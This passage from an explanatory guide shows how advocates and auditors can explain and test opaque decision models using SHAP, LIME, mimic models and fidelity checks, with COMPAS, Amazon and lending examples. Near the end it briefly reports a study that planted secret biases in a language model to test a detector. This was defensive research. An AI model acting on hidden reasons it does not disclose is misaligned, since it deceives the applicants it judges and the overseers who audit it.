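The method can expose a serious fault when used with care. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. A benefits model could make a similar mistake by relying on an office code or a form number.

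### SHAP and the Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. In SHAP the members are features, and they divide the difference between the person's output and a starting value. The score of feature i is

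φ(i) = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is any set of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the output when i becomes known in addition to S. The Shapley value of i is therefore the average change in the output when i becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features can become known one at a time.

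Suppose a lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay. Feature A is a late payment on file, and feature B is a recent change of address. The output is 0.50 with neither feature known, 0.40 with A, 0.45 with B and 0.20 with both.

| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
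| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The scores add up to −0.30, which is the whole change from 0.50 to 0.20. Alone, A lowers the output by 0.10 and B lowers it by 0.05. The remaining 0.15 appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that add up one score per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The scores plus the starting value sum to the model's output for that person. A missing feature gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual weights lacks at least one of these properties.

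The proof takes the values v(S) as given, but most models cannot run with a feature missing, so someone has to decide what "not known" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed attribution methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of them make such assumptions, so anyone who reports the scores should state them.

### Choices that change the scores

One way to handle an unknown feature is to take its value from a comparison person, called the baseline. In the example, 0.50 could be the output for someone who has no late payment and no recent move but otherwise matches the applicant. If the comparison person has also moved recently, the starting value is 0.45 and the move no longer distinguishes the two people.

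| Baseline | Starting value | Late payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|
| No late payment, no move | 0.50 | −0.175 | −0.125 |
| No late payment, recent move | 0.45 | −0.25 | 0 |
| An equal mix of the two | 0.475 | −0.2125 | −0.0625 |

All three rows are correct for the same model and applicant, but they answer different questions. An institution that wanted to play down the move could choose the second row.

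The choice of baseline can even change the sign of a feature's score. For a linear model, if the baseline is the average applicant, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. In the means test, the family with an iron roof, a motorcycle and two children came to 8,300. Suppose 60 percent of applicants have iron roofs, 20 percent own motorcycles and the average household has three children. The average prediction is then 4,300, and the family's scores are +1,000 for the roof, +2,400 for the motorcycle and +600 for the children. If the baseline is instead a household with none of these, which comes to 4,000, the scores are +2,500, +3,000 and −1,200. The formula subtracts 600 for every child, so the parents would be puzzled to hear that their children raised the figure, which is true only because they have fewer children than average.

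According to the SHAP documentation, the software fills in unknown features from background data that the user supplies. If the user supplies a row of zeros, the software compares a loan applicant with someone whose age and income are both zero. For someone refused a loan, recently approved applicants are probably the most useful comparison, because most people want to know how their case differed from the approved ones.

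Correlated features raise a harder problem. Suppose another model uses only late payments and gives a score of 0.20 to people who have one and 0.60 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have a late payment, but 75 percent of those who moved recently do. The applicant has a late payment and moved recently.

- The interventional method fills in an unknown feature without regard to the known ones. Knowing about the move changes nothing, so the late payment gets −0.20 and the move gets 0.
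- The conditional method fills it in from people who share the known features. Knowing about the move lowers the expected output from 0.40 to 0.30, because movers more often have late payments. The late payment then gets −0.15 and the move gets −0.05, although the model never uses the move.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP conditionally, but they often simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which leads to the interventional version. Researchers disagree about which is better. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues prefer the interventional method in nearly all cases because the conditional one treats association as cause. Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional method for managing risk because the interventional one queries the model about people who could hardly exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of pension contributions.

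For a decision subject, the interventional method seems the better default, because it is false to tell people that their move counted when the model didn't use it. Rudin thinks ProPublica, a news organisation, made a related mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear formula that included race to the program's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, but Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. To avoid testing combinations of features that no real person could have, an intermediary can change closely linked features together and report one score for the group.

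The number of queries determines the cost and how stable the scores are. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) gives typical defaults of 500 queries for each SHAP explanation and 5,000 for LIME, but the actual number for SHAP depends on the version. Kernel SHAP, which works with any model, by default re-evaluates the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features, or 2,088 times for 20 features. Another version goes through the features in random order, forwards and backwards. According to the SHAP documentation, one such cycle takes 42 evaluations for 20 features, each covering every row of background data. Ten cycles with 100 rows can therefore take 42,000 outputs. At one cent each, that is 420 dollars to explain one decision. Using fewer cycles saves money but increases the random error, and halving that error takes about four times as many cycles.

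An advice centre can avoid most of this work by comparing the applicant with one person who differs in only a few ways. Four differences give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, which a caseworker could type in by hand. The resulting Shapley values are exact for that comparison.

Rawal and colleagues point out that queries also reveal less when the system returns only yes or no. If the lender in the example approves everyone at 0.30 or above, three of the four combinations give "approved" and only the last "refused". The late payment and the move then each get half the blame, which hides the difference between them.

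An intermediary who cannot program may be able to have a language model run the queries. Liu and Yang gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a tool that returned only a model's predictions, and Astra typically took 16 minutes to write a formula for the whole model. On average, the formulas accounted for 97.6 percent of the variation in the models' outputs. But half of them had 128 terms or more, and a formula that long is easier for a program to check than for a patient to read.

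### What gradient methods need

Gradient methods measure slopes, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. The best-known, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline to the person's values. For each feature, it multiplies the average slope along that line by the difference between the person's value and the baseline value, so the result also depends on the baseline.

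Calculating the slopes normally requires the model's weights, which outsiders rarely have. The model's output must also change smoothly as its inputs change. The output of a tree ensemble, such as Rotterdam's fraud model, changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Someone who can see a smooth model's scores could estimate the slopes by changing each input slightly, but if they can see only a yes-or-no answer, such small changes would hardly ever alter it.

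### From scores to a sentence

Before writing anything for the decision subject, the intermediary needs to know what the numbers measure. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that a LIME number for a numerical feature is a slope, not a contribution. If LIME gives −3 points per late payment, and the applicant has four late payments against an average of one, the contribution compared with the average is −9 points. SHAP scores may be in log-odds, a scale for probabilities, in which case a score of −0.5 lowers a probability of 50 percent to about 38 percent, but one of 10 percent to about 6 percent.

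The comparison belongs in the sentence, because the scores mean little without it. "Your late payment caused 58 percent of the refusal" is arithmetically tempting, since 0.175 is 58 percent of 0.30. But the share depends on the baseline, and it would be 100 percent in the second row of the baseline table. It also depends on splitting the joint effect equally. A more careful version would be:

> The lender's model estimated your chance of repaying at 20 percent. It would have estimated 50 percent for a person with the same details but no late payment or recent move. The late payment lowered the estimate more than the move did, and together they lowered it more than they would have separately.

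This describes only the model's calculation. The applicant cannot conclude from it that moving house makes people worse at repaying, or that the lender will approve them once they have lived at the address for a year. The word "because" is risky for the same reason. Rawal and colleagues explained one diabetes prediction for a 30-year-old in two ways. Age raised the predicted risk according to SHAP but lowered it according to their own method, which measures how much knowing the age helps someone guess the model's output. It would be unsafe to write "Your risk is higher because of your age" without saying what the score measures.

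A low score needs similar care. Even if ethnicity scores zero, the model may still use an address that is closely correlated with it, so the intermediary should not write that ethnicity played no part. Careful wording also doesn't guarantee that the scores reflect how the model works, which must be tested separately. Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and a letter to an applicant could say "a summary of how the model treated your case".

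In the letter, the intermediary should also state the values on file and ask whether they are correct: "The lender has recorded one late payment, in March. Is that right?" The applicant may know that the payment was on time, which querying the model cannot reveal. If only two features matter, the intermediary can leave out the Shapley values and give the four outputs: 50 percent with neither, 40 with the late payment, 45 with the move and 20 with both. The applicant can then see the joint effect without accepting a rule for dividing it between the two features.

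## Explaining decisions from past records alone

An advocate who cannot query a model may still have records of its decisions, such as a spreadsheet of 500 past applications and their results. If no household in the spreadsheet has an iron roof but no motorcycle, the advocate can only estimate what the model would decide for such a household.

### How people gather records, and who is missing

People can request their own records and pool them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 Uber drivers in the UK, covering more than 1.5 million trips. The drivers had authorised Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, to make the requests. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, so the researchers wrote a program to clean and join them. The pooled data showed that after Uber began setting prices trip by trip, it kept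 as much as half the fare on some trips, which drivers could not see in the app.

Another way is scraping, in which a program saves what a system shows to the public. *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes how the news organisation The Markup ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon in one day and saved the first page of results for each.

Public bodies also hold records. ProPublica got its COMPAS scores through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. In the EU, the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities inspect the training and testing data of high-risk systems, but Rawal and colleagues point out that this access doesn't normally include running new cases.

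The people in the records may differ from everyone else. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from villages and 500 from town, and refuses 100 from each group. A village association asks applicants in both places to donate their decision letters. In the villages, 80 of the 100 refused applicants respond, but only 40 of the 400 approved ones. In town, one person in ten responds whatever the result, which gives 10 refusals and 40 approvals. The donated records show a refusal rate of 67 percent in the villages and 20 percent in town, although the lender refused 20 percent of both groups. The association could avoid this bias by signing people up before they hear the result, or detect it by asking the lender for its totals.

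Selection bias in who donates records matters less if the records contain every feature the model uses. A model normally gives the same output for the same input, whoever donated the record, so missing people leave gaps in the data but don't make the remaining records wrong.

The Markup's choices also limited what it could learn from its records. It kept the 3,492 searches whose first page included one of Amazon's own or exclusive brands, removed paid placements and compared the first remaining product with the second. This left 1,415 pairs. The records lacked return rates and other factors that Amazon may use, and the reporters left out price because pack sizes varied.

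### Training a mimic model

A mimic model is a second model trained to copy the first one's outputs. Outsiders can query the mimic as often as they like. The method has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the records, perhaps a fifth.
2. Train a model on the rest to predict the institution's output, such as the score it gave, and not what later happened to the person.
3. Compare the mimic's predictions with the real outputs in the records set aside.
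4. Explain the mimic, by reading it if it is simple enough or by using a method such as SHAP if it is not.

A readable model that imitates the opaque one avoids one layer of approximation, but *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) warns that sets of rules trained on decision records are often either inaccurate or too complex to understand.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, used mimics that add up one curve for each feature and, in some versions, a few combined effects for pairs of features. They first tested the method on a known formula that scored police stops in New York by adding 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in clothing. From 126,457 records with 40 features, the mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other features zero. In a second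 test, they trained a mimic on 16 features from the Chicago police, who say their risk score uses only eight. The mimic gave importance to those eight and none to the rest, which included race and sex.

The method worked much less well on COMPAS, where the mimic's typical error was about 2 points on a 1-to-10 scale. If scores were spread evenly over that scale, always guessing the average would give a typical error of about 2.9. A more complex mimic did no better, and adding 3,000 records to the original set of just under 7,000 reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98.

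The records probably lacked something that COMPAS uses. To test this, Tan and colleagues trained another model on the same records to predict who would actually be rearrested. If COMPAS used a helpful fact that was missing from the records, both models should make larger errors for the same people. The two models' errors had a small positive correlation for COMPAS, between 0.10 and 0.13, and a correlation close to zero for three other scoring systems. Advocates can run this test only if they know what happened to people afterwards, and they rarely know this for welfare decisions.

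Missing features can make an explanation false as well as imprecise. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) point out in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the available data contain none of the 22 COMPAS questionnaire items on education, work and substance abuse. If people's answers vary with age, a mimic model will use age as a substitute for them and show the wrong effect for age. This objection also applies to Tan and colleagues' COMPAS mimic.

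Assuming the wrong shape for an effect can also mislead. ProPublica assumed in its formula that each year of age changes the score by the same amount. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the raw score falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by 0.021 a year after 50. A straight line cannot fit this curve, and if racial groups differ in age, the formula may attribute some of the remaining difference to race. Rudin and colleagues' estimate also rests on assumptions that only the company could confirm.

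### Equally accurate mimics with different reasons

Even a mimic that matches every record may work differently from the real model. Suppose that in the means-test records, every household with an iron roof owns a motorcycle and no other household does. The real formula adds 2,500 for the roof and 3,000 for the motorcycle. One mimic could add 5,500 for the roof and nothing for the motorcycle, and another could do the reverse. Both would match every record. For a childless household with an iron roof and no motorcycle, the first mimic gives 9,500, the second 4,000 and the real model 6,500. Because the cut-off is 8,000, the first mimic would wrongly class the household as not qualifying.

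Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) credits the idea to Leo Breiman, a statistician, and defines a Rashomon set as all the models that satisfy

loss of the model ≤ (1 + ε) × loss of the best model found

Loss is a measure of error, and ε is the tolerance. If the best model is wrong in 28 percent of cases and ε is 0.11, the set includes every model that is wrong in up to about 31 percent. Two models in the set may give a person different decisions, or the same decision based on different features. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the second possibility decision-basis multiplicity. It is harder to notice because comparing the models' decisions won't reveal it.

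The Markup's Amazon audit became a test of how much this matters. The original mimic, a random forest in which many decision trees vote, correctly predicted which of two products Amazon had placed first 73.2 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 63.5 percent without the information on whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive, and was 70.7 percent with that information alone.

The Markup published the data and code in *Amazon Brands and Exclusives*, and Rawal and colleagues used them to train five mimics. The table gives each mimic's accuracy and its own measure of how important four of the seven features were. Each mimic's seven importance values add up to about 1. One feature was a random number that The Markup had included as a control.

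| Mimic | Accuracy | Amazon brand | Reviews | Sold by Amazon | Random number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, The Markup's settings | 0.69 | 0.853 | 0.055 | 0.052 | 0.010 |
| Random forest, default settings | 0.69 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.082 | 0.233 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.650 | 0.042 | 0.177 | 0.027 |
| Logistic regression that drops weak features | 0.72 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic regression that shrinks all weights | 0.69 | 0.587 | 0.032 | 0.245 | 0.018 |

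The SHAP scores also depended on which mimic was used. Reviews ranked second in The Markup's forest, but only the brand had any importance in the mimic that drops weak features. Rawal and colleagues conclude that a company could contest such an audit by choosing a different mimic.

That objection is fair for the lower ranks but not for the main finding, since the brand came first in all five. The mimics also weren't equally credible. The default forest gave the random number almost as much importance as the brand, which is a good reason to distrust its ranking. Including a random number is easy, and an auditor can ignore any feature that scores no higher than it does.

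In the original audit, The Markup retrained its model without each feature in turn and with each feature alone, and checked the random forest's built-in importance measure. The audit did not depend on SHAP either, although Rawal and colleagues describe it as if it did. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay then found the same tendency in a different set of searches, which they collected through a browser extension. Amazon's brands ranked above products with similar observable characteristics.

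Amazon told The Markup that it does not favour its own brands in search, and that listings marked "featured from our brands" were merchandising placements, not search results. About 84 percent of the Amazon products in first place had this label. The records show what shoppers saw, but not whether the search program ranked those products first or another program inserted them.

The sensible response to the Rashomon effect is to train several kinds of mimic and report only what they agree on. *VAR* (2025) describes more thorough versions, which measure a feature's importance across all the good models researchers can find. Mimics don't always disagree much. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the main results changed only slightly across three models of a language model's choices. But agreement doesn't help if all the mimics lack the same feature.

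### Rule of Thumb explanations

Rawal and colleagues proposed their Rule of Thumb method in August 2026 as an alternative to mimics. It measures how much each fact about a person helps someone guess the model's output. The guess has the form

C(x) ≈ F( G + sum of f_j(x_j) over all j in J )

Here C(x) is the model's output for person x, J is the set of features the guesser knows, and x_j is the person's value for feature j. G is the starting value when nothing is known, and f_j turns x_j into an amount to add or subtract. F leaves the sum unchanged for numerical outputs and turns it into a probability for yes-or-no decisions.

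The same amounts have to work whichever features are known. During training, the program therefore hides features at random and adjusts G and every f_j to make the guess from the remaining ones as accurate as possible. Formally, it minimises

sum over all records x and all sets J of [ p^|J| × (1 − p)^(n − |J|) ] × error of the guess

where n is the number of features and p is the chance that each one stays visible. The first bracket is the probability of seeing exactly the features in J. After training, f_j(x_j) is the score of feature j for that person.

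SHAP scores measure how a model's output changes from a baseline, so computing them requires the model's outputs for people who may not exist. Rule of Thumb uses only real cases and their outputs. It fits one formula for all the records, works with plain yes-or-no decisions, and can include facts that the model never received. Because it uses no invented test cases, a model built to behave well only on such cases cannot distort its explanations.

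In the Amazon data, the brand usually scored highest, and "sold by Amazon" often came second. Rawal and colleagues take the second result as a new sign that Amazon may also favour other companies' brands when it sells them itself, and say that this sign did not show up in the mimics. But two of their logistic mimics also ranked "sold by Amazon" second.

In The Markup's analysis, "sold by Amazon" alone picked the right product 61.5 percent of the time, more than any other single feature except the brand. But removing it from the full model lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, about the same as removing the random number. Amazon sells nearly all its own brands itself, so "sold by Amazon" may have scored well mostly because it indicates the brand.

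For text, the method treats each fragment of a word as a feature. Rawal and colleagues tried it on a language model that predicts the outcomes of appeals in Indian courts. They fitted the formula to 401 cases and used it to explain the model's predictions in 101 others. Law students had marked the passages they thought mattered. The chance that a marked passage scored higher than an unmarked one was 0.77 for Rule of Thumb, 0.74 for SHAP, 0.62 for LIME and 0.47 for random scores. These figures measure agreement with the law students, who may have marked different passages from those the model relied on.

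Rule of Thumb was also much faster than SHAP. Fitting the formula and producing the first explanation took 1,160 seconds, and each later explanation took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP took 1,320 seconds per explanation on average. All 101 explanations therefore took about 20 minutes with Rule of Thumb and would take about 37 hours with SHAP. The difference hardly matters for a small table. The 283 Amazon explanations took less than a second with Rule of Thumb and about five minutes with SHAP.

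### When a feature the model never uses gets a score

Because Rule of Thumb measures what predicts the output, it can give a high score to a feature that the model does not use. Suppose a lender's model uses only the applicant's district and gives everyone in the North 70 points and everyone in the South 30. The records cover 1,000 applicants from two ethnic groups. Group A has 450 people in the North and 50 in the South, and group B has the reverse. The correlation between district and ethnicity is then 0.8.

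If training hides each feature half the time, an applicant from group B in the South gets −16.2 for district and −9.5 for ethnicity, although the lender's model contains no information about ethnicity. The table compares the resulting guesses with the real averages.

| What the guesser knows | Rule of Thumb guess | Real average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| The applicant lives in the South | 33.8 | 30 |
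| The applicant belongs to group B | 40.5 | 34 |
| Both | 24.3 | 30 |

The guesses are compromises because the same two amounts have to work both together and separately. They also depend on how often training hides features. If it hides each one only a tenth of the time, the ethnicity score shrinks to −3.3 and the district score becomes −17.6. The objective has a single best solution under fairly mild conditions, so two analysts with the same settings should get the same scores. But Rule of Thumb is itself a simple model fitted to the records, and a company could still contest the result by choosing different settings, much as it could choose a different mimic.

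SHAP involves a similar choice. In this example, the interventional version gives −20 for district and 0 for ethnicity, while the conditional version gives −12 and −8. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither version is right in general. They call interventional scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data. Rule of Thumb scores are closer to conditional ones.

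Such scores can help show unequal effects. In the example, group B averages 34 points and group A averages 66, and the lender cannot dismiss that gap by saying its model ignores ethnicity. Chen and colleagues note that conditional scores can reveal this kind of hidden dependence, but so can a plain check of correlations. An advocate who only wants to show the gap can report the two averages.

The same scores are misleading as an explanation of one decision, because anyone else in the South would also have received 30. An applicant from group A in the South would get +9.5 for ethnicity and still have a score of 30. Chen and colleagues tested this on a model of loan defaults. They changed each applicant's top-ranked features to average values, one after another, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking.

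Records are sometimes enough to tell the two explanations apart. In the example, the advocate can compare the 50 people from group A in the South with the 450 from group B there and see that all of them got 30 points. If nobody from group A lived in the South and nobody from group B lived in the North, no analysis of the records could tell the explanations apart.

Rule of Thumb can also miss a feature that matters, because it adds up a separate amount for each feature. In the invented loan model, a motorcycle has opposite effects in town and in villages. If 625 of every 1,000 applicants live in town and motorcycles are equally common in both places, these effects cancel out and the motorcycle's score is zero for everyone. A mimic made of decision trees could find that the motorcycle's effect depends on where the applicant lives.

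The only published tests of Rule of Thumb appear to be by the team that developed it, so for now an advocate should probably use it alongside other methods.

### Choosing a method

An advocate who wants to show which facts go along with good or bad results can use Rule of Thumb, or compare group averages if there are only a few facts to check. Several mimics are better for finding out which features the model probably uses and how it combines them, provided they predict the set-aside records well.

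Neither method can establish why the model refused a particular person. The best evidence in the records is a pair of applicants who match on every recorded feature except one and got different results. Even then, an unrecorded feature may explain the difference. If there is no such pair, the advocate can use a reason common to all the mimics, provided they also predict that person's result correctly. A mimic with 70 percent accuracy gets three decisions in ten wrong, and for those people it would explain a result they did not receive. In the letter, the advocate should call the reason "likely" and ask the institution to confirm it.

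The number of records needed depends on the model and on what each record contains. As with queries, four households' scores can be enough to recover the invented means test if the households differ in the right ways. For more complex scores, about 1,000 records is a reasonable starting point for a mimic. The COMPAS mimic's error was 2.1 with 1,000 records, hardly worse than with the full set, so asking for missing features would have helped more than asking for records on more people.

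Yes-or-no results require more records. A traditional guideline in medical statistics, which some researchers dispute, is to have at least ten cases of the rarer result for each weight in a formula. With 20 features and a refusal rate of 10 percent, that means 200 refusals and about 2,000 records. Rawal and colleagues give no minimum for Rule of Thumb, but it also fits at least one weight per feature, so the same guideline seems a sensible starting point for tables of facts. An advocate with fewer records can fit the formula to several random halves of them and drop any feature whose score changes sign.

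## Checking whether an explanation is true to the model

An institution asked to explain a model's decision may give an explanation that is clear and reasonable but false. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. It is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation sounds, and from whether the decision was right.

Telling the refused town applicant in the invented loan model "Your income is too low" would be plausible but false, because the model does not use income. An explanation that is true to the model is "Your motorcycle lowered your score from 60 to 45", even though it sounds odd. Neither explanation shows whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

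Nobody can judge fidelity just by reading an explanation. Rawal and colleagues measured plausibility when they compared explanations of court predictions with passages that law students had marked. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) also points out that no list of a model's true reasons exists to compare an explanation with. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by changing the input and seeing whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

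### Early failures

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers. Some popular explanation methods, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the model, still produced almost the same highlights. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so these highlights could not have shown what the trained model had learned.

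Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues later compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, according to Sarpong and Commey. A correlation of 1 means both explanations rank the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

Sarpong and Commey trace much of this disagreement to five choices that users rarely see:

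- what it means for a feature to be absent (this matters for SHAP)
- which case or group the method compares the person with (SHAP and Integrated Gradients)
- what route it follows from the comparison case to the real one (Integrated Gradients)
- which altered cases count as close (LIME)
- what quantity it passes back through the layers of a neural network (some methods for images)

They also propose a ten-item checklist for studies to report such choices. But knowing the choices isn't enough to tell whether an explanation is accurate, so someone still has to test it.

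### Removing, keeping and changing features

Three common tests compare the model's score for the real file with its score for altered versions. The score, s, measures support for the result the person received. If the person was refused, for example, s could be their risk points.

comprehensiveness = s(all features) − s(all except the top features)

sufficiency = s(all features) − s(only the top features)

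infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's score drops when the top features are removed. Higher is better, because removing features that matter should lower the score a lot. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the top features are kept. Despite the name, lower is better, because the score should hardly change if those features are enough to produce the result. Infidelity measures how badly the attribution scores predict the effect of small changes to the input, and zero is perfect.

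*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a small example in which these tests conflict. Suppose a loan applicant has 20 risk points and four facts on file, A, B, C and D. Removing a fact means replacing it with a harmless value.

| Facts left in the file | Risk points |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| All but A | 8 |
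| All but B | 17 |
| All but C | 18 |
| All but D | 19 |
| Only A and B | 1 |
| Only B and C | 7 |
| Only C and D | 6 |
| Only A and D | 5 |

Three explanations give the facts different scores. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests use each explanation's two highest-scoring facts, and the infidelity test removes one fact at a time.

| Explanation | Scores for A, B, C, D | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
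|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 15 | 13 | 25.5 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 19 | 14 | 28 |

Each test favours a different explanation. X predicts perfectly what happens if one fact changes, so it suits an applicant who suspects a single error. But A and B alone produce only 1 point, so telling the applicant that these two facts were enough for a refusal would be wrong. Removing C and D takes away 19 of the 20 points, so Z is the best of the three for someone who could correct two facts at once.

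Like interventional SHAP, these tests can give the model inputs that are almost impossible in reality. Madsen and colleagues reduced this problem for text by training their language model on passages with missing words, so that inputs with gaps resemble its training data. For data in tables, the tester can replace a value with one from a similar real person.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* describes a check that takes only two extra queries. The tester changes the highest-scoring feature and then the lowest-scoring one by the same amount, and the first change should move the output more. The check can fail a correct SHAP explanation. In the invented means test, for example, SHAP gives the number of children a score of zero for a household with three children if the baseline is the average household, which also has three. But another child would still lower the predicted spending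 by 600.

### How often the tests disagree, and what to do about it

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these three tests can reverse each other's rankings, but do not estimate how often this happens. *DocXEval* (2026), which compared explanation methods for models that read documents, gives some indication. Some of its fidelity criteria had rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with one another, so two of them would put a random pair of methods in opposite order roughly three times in ten. Infidelity was unrelated to the other criteria, so it would order a pair differently from them about half the time.

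Shanklin and colleagues argue that "true to the model" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which altered cases would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They don't recommend one criterion for every purpose. Whoever reports a fidelity score should state these three choices and justify them by the purpose of the explanation.

They apply this to the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, calculated by comparing the refused applicant with an approved one. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the approved applicant should be someone who only just qualified, because the notice is meant to show where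 the refused person fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers allow this choice, but their illustration used a more favourable profile.

Joint effects are harder to attribute to individual factors. Suppose a short credit history and high card balances together raise a risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to credit history and card balances, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and credit applications. But correcting the card balance alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed items. If the balance on file is wrong, an applicant relying on the notice would have no reason to check it.

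Ranking reasons by the effect of changing each one alone would not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so both would appear irrelevant. It is probably safest to report joint effects as joint, even on a form with only a few lines.

### Stability and two impossibility results

An explanation that changes a lot between runs on the same model and file is unreliable, but one that stays the same can still be wrong. In the earlier LIME example with the wide neighbourhood, the fitted formula gives the motorcycle −1.7 points every time, although removing the motorcycle adds 15 points.

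A different test is to retrain the model and check whether the explanation changes. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable feature rankings in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. In their lending example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated. Over 20 retrainings on the same data, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest. The main reason the lender gives for refusing a loan could therefore depend on a random number used in training.

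Caraker and colleagues give a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be true to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning free of ties. The proof assumes only that training can produce good models that rank two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is true to both models has to change between them, so it is not stable.

They propose averaging the importance scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is uncertain. This is sensible for a general statement such as "income matters most to our system", but wrong for a refusal letter, which should describe the one model that refused the applicant.

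Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show whether a model's output rises or falls as a feature changes, even for a single fixed model. Suppose two lenders' models use only age. Both give 50 points at age 30, the baseline, and 60 points to an applicant aged 45. SHAP gives age +10 in both cases. One model's score keeps rising with age, while the other's peaks at 40 and is falling by 45, so the applicant cannot tell from the +10 whether being slightly older would raise or lower their score.

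The theorem generalises this example. In the worst case, these attribution scores are no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to changes near the person's own values. The theorem applies to features that can take many values, baselines that include people unlike the applicant, and models as flexible as a typical neural network. It does not apply if the model is known to be linear. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They advise deciding on the exact question and querying the model repeatedly. In the example, the model's scores for ages 44 and 46 would answer the question.

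### Planting a known cause

The most direct way to test an explanation method is to use it on a model whose reasons the tester already knows. An auditor could do this in four steps:

1. Add an artificial rule to a copy of the model, such as subtracting 20 points from applications sent on a Monday.
2. Find decisions that the rule changed and others that it did not.
3. Produce explanations for both groups without telling the person who reads them which is which.
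4. Count how often the explanations give Monday as a main reason.

If the explanations name a known rule for 40 of 50 decisions it affected and 5 of 50 it did not, the method has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. It may perform worse on real decisions, because several weak influences are harder to find than one strong rule.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a language model to test a method for finding influences that models do not mention. They instructed the model to favour or disfavour certain loan applicants, either secretly or while stating the reason openly. In 80 tests, the method detected 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

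A planted cause must be a fact about the model, not only about the data. Rawal and colleagues altered a diabetes dataset so that age was no longer correlated with the disease. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, which the researchers counted as an error. That is fair if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But the trained model may still have used age, and if it did, the explanations were accurate about the model.

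### Explanations that hide the real reason

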